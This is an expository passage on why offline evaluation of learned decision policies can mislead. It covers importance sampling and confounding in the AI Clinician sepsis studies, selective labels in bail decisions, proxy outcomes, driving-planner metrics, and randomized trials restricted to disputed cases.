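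$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $R_n$ is the outcome for patient $n$, such as 1 for survival and 0 for death. At each decision $t$, $\pi_e$ is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action $a_t$ in the patient's state $s_t$, and $\pi_b$ is the probability that doctors would. The weight $w_n$ is the product of the ratios $\pi_e/\pi_b$ over all of the patient's decisions.

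Take nine patients with one decision each, and a policy that always recommends the same drug:

| Condition | Treatment | Patients | Survivors | Weight of each patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Drug | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mild | Something else | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Severe | Drug | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Severe | Something else | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Doctors gave the drug to half of the mild patients and one in five severe patients, so each mild patient who got it counts twice and the one severe patient who got it counts five times. Both of those mild patients lived and the severe patient died, so the policy's estimated survival rate is (2 + 2 + 0)/9, or 44%, compared with an actual rate of 67%. If the severe patient had lived, the estimate would have been 100%.

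The weights are also wrong if the records leave out how ill people were. Doctors would then appear to have given the drug to three patients in nine regardless of condition. Each of the three would get a weight of 3, and the estimate would rise from 44% to 67% because the drug had gone mostly to mild patients. Statisticians call severity a confounder because it affects both the treatment and the outcome.

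The number of usable records falls quickly as the number of decisions per patient grows. If doctors agree with a policy on 70% of decisions, and a hospital stay involves 13 decisions, only about 1% of patients will have received the policy's treatment throughout, assuming the agreements are independent. At 50% agreement, the share falls to one patient in 8,192.

Gottesman and colleagues measured this for sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. Blood pressure often falls dangerously, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The researchers trained a policy on intensive care records to choose doses of both every four hours. On average, 25 of the 3,855 test patients received treatment that matched the policy at every step. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared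 with 13 for the typical patient. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients at every step.

Such small samples make estimates vary widely, so researchers often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. This keeps the estimate within the range of possible values but introduces bias. Never treating anyone scored best in the sepsis data under one weighted method. Only patients who had received neither treatment counted toward that estimate, and they were less ill to begin with.

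The program's departures from the doctors' treatments changed from run to run. It grouped patients into 100 clusters before learning, and when the researchers repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments. The method and data were the same each time, so many of each policy's departures probably had more to do with the clustering than with medicine.

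### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used 17,083 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital to train a policy for the same two treatments. For each four-hour period, the program assigned the patient to one of 750 states and chose one of 25 combinations of doses. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The researchers then tested the policy on 79,073 stays at other American hospitals.

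The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave and more vasopressors, which it would have used 30% of the time instead of 17%. Its estimated value under weighted importance sampling was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The team also reported that patients died least often when the doctors' doses matched the policy's, and that mortality rose as the gap between the doses grew.

The first result looks too good. Without the small discount for delayed rewards, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8%, and including the discount makes the rate even lower. In the test hospitals, 16.4% of the patients died. Better dosing would therefore have had to prevent at least half of the deaths, yet according to the same paper, 10 to 15 years of attempts at new treatments had all failed.

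To avoid discarding nearly every patient, the researchers assumed that the policy would follow its own recommendation 99% of the time and choose something else the other 1%. Every patient then gets some weight, but if the 1% is split evenly among the other 24 combinations, a single mismatch reduces a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal. The estimate still depends mostly on patients whose doctors agreed with the policy.

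Doctors came close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time. They gave vasopressors only 17% of the time, so in at least seven out of ten of those matches they gave none. Patients who don't need vasopressors are generally less ill, so we would expect fewer of them to die regardless of how good the policy is.

Gottesman and colleagues had demonstrated the problem earlier that year, in a paper co-written by Komorowski and two others from his team. They plotted deaths against the gap between the dose the doctor gave and the dose their own policy recommended, and found the same pattern, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. They then made the same plot for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Most of the possible doses were tiny compared with the largest ones, so a large gap usually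 meant that the doctor had given a large dose, and doctors give large doses to very sick patients.

### Objections and replies

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the AI Clinician paper's own results, giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' care. They argued that the method barely tests a policy on difficult cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good treatment, the death counts against the doctors but barely affects the score of a policy that would have treated the patient differently, because the method gives that patient almost no weight when scoring the policy.

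Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-drug estimate reflects only the healthiest patients, and that this effect can't explain their policy's score because it uses more vasopressors than doctors do. That rules out the simplest version of the objection, but a policy could treat many patients actively and still be scored without counting most deaths among the sickest. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of a policy that withholds treatment only from critical patients. Doctors rarely do that, so most of the deaths would drop out of the estimate and this terrible policy would score very well.

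The reply also acknowledges that, where the two policies differ, little can be inferred about whether the doctors or the program chose better. For judging departures, this concedes the main point, because the records that count most are those where the program and the doctors agree.

The team had limited the program to actions that doctors took reasonably often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time, but in the rest they had chosen it less often. Recommending rare actions is risky because a few patients who happen to do well can make those actions look excellent. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a 2019 explanation of why learned policies may recommend dangerous treatment for the sickest patients: the usual treatments have consistently poor results in these patients, while rare ones have high but noisy estimates.

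Jeter and colleagues also objected to the reward. Doctors use these treatments to keep blood pressure up from hour to hour, and a reward based only on survival gives the program no direct credit for doing so. Their own version of the program recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that this was a different model trained on far fewer patients, and that one patient proves little. They also noted that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels have sometimes worsened long-term survival.

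The reply is stronger on this point, because survival is much closer to the true objective than blood pressure is. But each stay gives only one survival result, which has to serve as evidence about a dozen or more decisions. For the test hospitals, the researchers also had to use death in hospital instead of death within 90 days, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a success.

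### Trials since then

Komorowski and colleagues described their work as a proof of concept and called for testing on real patients. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards in sepsis treatment and found that the AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than doctors in three of them. They judged the choices by expert opinion about what is dangerous, without checking what happened to patients.

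The team has since run the program on batches of recent British data for off-duty doctors to review. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next step, a study of 64 doctors and patients that would run the program at the bedside in four intensive care units. In early 2026 the registry listed it as not yet enrolling. The study is meant to prepare for a large randomized trial, so eight years after the original claim there was still no trial of whether following the policy saves lives.

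Other trials have tested the general direction of its advice. ARISE FLUIDS assigned adults with septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, to either less fluid and earlier vasopressors or more fluid and later vasopressors. *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*, a statement from MRINZ, a research institute that helped run the trial, says it included 1,000 patients in 51 hospitals. According to *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*, from St Emlyn's, patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the first 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs was less common with earlier vasopressors, at 0.6% against 5.0%.

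The trial applied one rule to all patients, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from tailoring doses to each patient. But its results make the general shift toward vasopressors a less likely explanation for the AI Clinician's very large estimated gain.

*Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed two randomized trials and nine observational studies on the same question. Neither trial found a benefit on its main measure. Among the observational studies, four linked earlier vasopressors to fewer deaths, one to more deaths and three to no difference. The sickest patients tend to get vasopressors soonest, and the studies also defined "early" differently, so their results could easily differ even if the drug's effect were always the same.

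Repeating an analysis in a second set of records is cheaper than running a trial, but the result may be inconclusive. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) estimated that adding epinephrine to the standard vasopressor lowered mortality by 9.7 percentage points in one database. In another, the estimate was a rise of 0.7 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 28. The second database had only 568 patients, too few to confirm or refute the effect.

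A newer policy called OVISS, also trained by reinforcement learning, recommends when to add the drug vasopressin. As Zhang and colleagues recount, its developers used data from 3,608 patients and reported fewer deaths where doctors had followed the policy, which is the same type of evidence as the AI Clinician's matching doses. *ABC'S of AI* advises caution because the reported benefit is larger than trials of such drugs would suggest. In those trials, the risk of death was 0.95 times the usual risk (interval 0.87 to 1.04). Better timing or confounding might explain the difference.

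### A gain that disappeared

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, describes how easily an analysis can produce a false gain. Rhee trained policies to choose clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 Korean stroke patients. Importance sampling left an effective sample of 0.21%, or about 94 patients, which was too small to be useful. Rhee therefore used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the total reward a policy would collect.

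The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, with an extra penalty for early deterioration. In its most favorable result, the policy beat the doctors by 0.0101, on a scale where full recovery and death were about 1.4 apart. The difference is tiny, but the reported probability of one that large arising by chance was 0.0002.

Rhee then subtracted from each patient's outcome what a model had predicted from their condition on admission. The policy's lead fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain. A patient's condition on admission is the same whichever policy treats them afterward, so this subtraction should lower both policies' scores equally and leave the true gap unchanged. That the estimated gap shrank by three-quarters suggests that the evaluation model had mistaken differences between patients for effects of treatment. (The new reward also dropped a bonus for good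 recovery and an extra penalty for death, which may account for some of the fall.)

A common test for hidden confounders did not reveal the problem, because it estimates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result, and here the records included severity. A small p-value would not reveal it either, because it accounts for random variation and not bias. Rhee works for a company in the field and studied one country's registry, but other teams can easily repeat the before-and-after comparison.

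### Outcomes that nobody could observe

In bail decisions, some outcomes are missing. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so the records can't show whether the judge was right to jail that person. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) calls this the selective labels problem. The available data come from the decisions that the new system is supposed to improve.

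*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the New York bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, offers a partial solution, and also showed that a model of the judges could outperform them. Some judges release far more people than others, but the way courts assign cases gives both kinds similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 14 miss court. A policy then picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If seven of those ten had missed court, 11 absences remain. As with the strict judge, 20 people are now in jail, but there are three fewer absences. This calculation needs no guesswork because all 90 were released, so it is on record whether each of them missed court.

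A model trained on defendants' actual behavior would have cut missed court dates by about 20% if it had chosen whom else to jail among the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges. The next fifth of judges jailed the same number of additional people and achieved roughly half that reduction.

This comparison can check the policy's departures only when it would jail someone a judge released. When the policy would release someone whom even lenient judges jail, nobody knows what that person would have done. For their most quoted estimate, that a policy could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in those missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records. Judges see things in court that the records leave out, so the jailed defendants may have been riskier than their records suggested.

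### When the outcome leaves something out

Besides missed court dates, a judge may care about violent crime, racial fairness, or whether a defendant will lose a job or the care of a child. Suppose a judge releases parents of young children whenever possible and accepts a few more missed court dates as a result. A policy rewarded for reducing missed court dates will jail some of those parents. It beats the judge on the recorded outcome, and more training may increase its lead, even if each of these departures makes things worse by the judge's full set of aims.

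That is drift, but a check against missed court dates would count it as improvement because the check uses the same measure as the reward. Collecting more cases or perfectly estimating what would have happened wouldn't help, since both only measure the wrong thing more precisely.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested for omitted aims by looking at other outcomes. Their simulated policy reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and they could make it reduce racial disparities in jailing at the same time. This is good evidence against the most obvious ones, but it can't cover aims that the court never recorded, such as keeping a family together.

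An outcome can also be a biased measure of what it represents. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites a study of software for allocating health resources, where using health costs as the measure of need could put Black patients at a disadvantage. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so software that accurately predicted costs underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

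Changing the target sometimes exposes a fault in the labels instead. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, yet Black patients in the United States report more pain than white patients with the same grade. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on the same kind of X-ray to predict patients' reported pain rather than the radiologist's grade.

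The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. So the images contained information related to these patients' pain that the standard grade did not capture. Training a network to copy the grade would not have rewarded using that information, and measuring its agreement with the grade would have counted many of the useful departures as errors.

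This doesn't show that the network found the causes of the pain, since an image feature can accompany pain without causing it. It also doesn't show who would benefit from surgery. Doctors use the severity of arthritis to help decide who gets a knee replacement. Testing whether the network's scores would improve that decision would require comparing patients' pain after treatment.

### Recorded paths and simulated drives

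For self-driving cars, engineers can often run the policy in a simulator and observe the results. A simpler test compares the policy's planned path with the path a human driver took in the same situation. This test also measures agreement with the human, but it uses the distance between the two paths instead of counting matches.

The two tests can disagree because the recorded test puts the car back in the human's position before each new plan. Suppose a policy drifts sideways by 10 centimeters per second and never corrects itself. Over a three-second plan, it ends up 30 centimeters from the human's path, which looks like a small error. After 20 seconds of driving by itself, it is two meters off and possibly in the next lane. But a policy that safely changes lanes where the human stayed in lane may be more than three meters from the recorded path without making a mistake.

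In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla and colleagues measured many driving networks' error against recordings and how well the networks drove. Two networks with the same average error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Better choices of test data and error measure made the two results match more closely, but a low error alone still didn't guarantee good driving.

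Dauner and colleagues found a sharper conflict between matching human paths and driving well in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). One of their planners received only the center of the lane and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other traffic. It scored 86 out of 100 for matching human paths and about 50 for driving in simulation. A mostly rule-based planner, which tried out several paths in its own small simulation and chose the best, scored 42 for matching and more than 90 for driving. Ranking the two by how closely they matched people would have selected the worse driver.

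*Bench2Drive* (2024), a set of simulated driving tests, shows that the problem also affects networks that drive directly from camera images. One such network, UniAD, had an average error of 0.73 meters against recorded paths. The path-planning version of another, TCP, had an average error of 1.70 meters but drove considerably better in the simulator.

The driving score is a proxy that combines measures such as collisions, progress and comfort. Dauner and colleagues' rule-based planner picked its paths with a similar formula, which gave it an advantage on that test. Simulated drivers may also yield more readily than real ones, and a policy trained in a simulator could learn to rely on this. A high score in that simulator therefore needs checking on a different simulator and eventually on a road.

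### Randomizing the disputed cases

No simulator faithfully models a patient with sepsis, and reweighting records can't correct for unrecorded confounders. A randomized trial avoids both problems. For each disputed case, researchers randomly choose whether to follow the human's recommendation or the policy's, then compare the outcomes of the two groups. Randomization should make severity similar in both groups, even if nobody measured it.

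Restricting the trial to disputed cases greatly reduces the number of patients it needs, because patients who get the same recommendation from both can't show which is better. Suppose doctors and a policy disagree about 10% of patients, and that following the policy in those cases would lower the rate of bad outcomes from 20% to 15%. A trial with about 1,800 disputed patients would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. To find them, the team would have to run the policy on about 18,000 patients.

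A conventional trial would assign every patient either to the doctors or to the policy. If patients with undisputed cases also have a 20% rate of bad outcomes, the overall rate would fall only from 20% to 19.5%, and the trial would need about 200,000 patients. In general, if a share $d$ of cases is disputed, the overall effect is $d$ times the effect among disputed cases, so a conventional trial must follow roughly $1/d^2$ times as many patients as the smaller trial. It must recruit only roughly $1/d$ times as many, because most patients recruited to the smaller trial turn out to have undisputed cases.

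*Comparing diagnostic tests* (Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues, 2013) gives the statistics for medical tests. In one example from earlier research, giving both tests to everyone and following up only the people with conflicting results was nearly four times as efficient as a conventional trial. The gain in efficiency can be larger for software, which costs little to run on every case.

Such a trial is ethical only if informed people are unsure which recommendation is better. A doctor who has seen both may no longer be unsure. For example, a doctor who learns that the policy found a possible fracture may refuse to randomize whether to act on it. Hooper and colleagues therefore recommend randomly assigning each patient to a trial arm before anyone runs the tests, and show that this loses no precision with the right analysis. It also lets patients consent and receive their assignment in the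 same visit.

Trials usually can't test the most extreme departures. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes VASSPR, a trial that compares adding vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors is low with waiting until that dose is four times as high. Both rules fall within the range of current practice, and doctors can make exceptions for individual patients. These precautions are sensible, but a trial that follows them can't show whether a policy is right when it recommends something no doctor would do. Expert review, small studies or animal research would have to justify such a treatment before a trial could test it.

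Courts can't easily randomize who is jailed, but they could randomize whether the judge sees the policy's recommendation. Hospitals can do the same with doctors. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's suggestions affect what doctors prescribe. A trial of advice measures the effect of giving it, which is weaker than the effect of the policy if people often ignore the advice. If doctors follow only half of the disputed recommendations, and those are typical of the rest, the difference in outcomes is half as large and the trial needs about four times as many patients.

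When treatment involves a series of decisions, a trial that randomizes one disputed dose and leaves later doses to the doctors measures the advantage of that one step, as in the performance difference lemma. A dose that helps only if the policy also chooses the next one would look like a mistake. To test the whole policy, researchers can randomly assign each patient to the policy or the doctors at the first dispute and keep that assignment for the rest of the stay, while letting doctors intervene if the patient is in danger.
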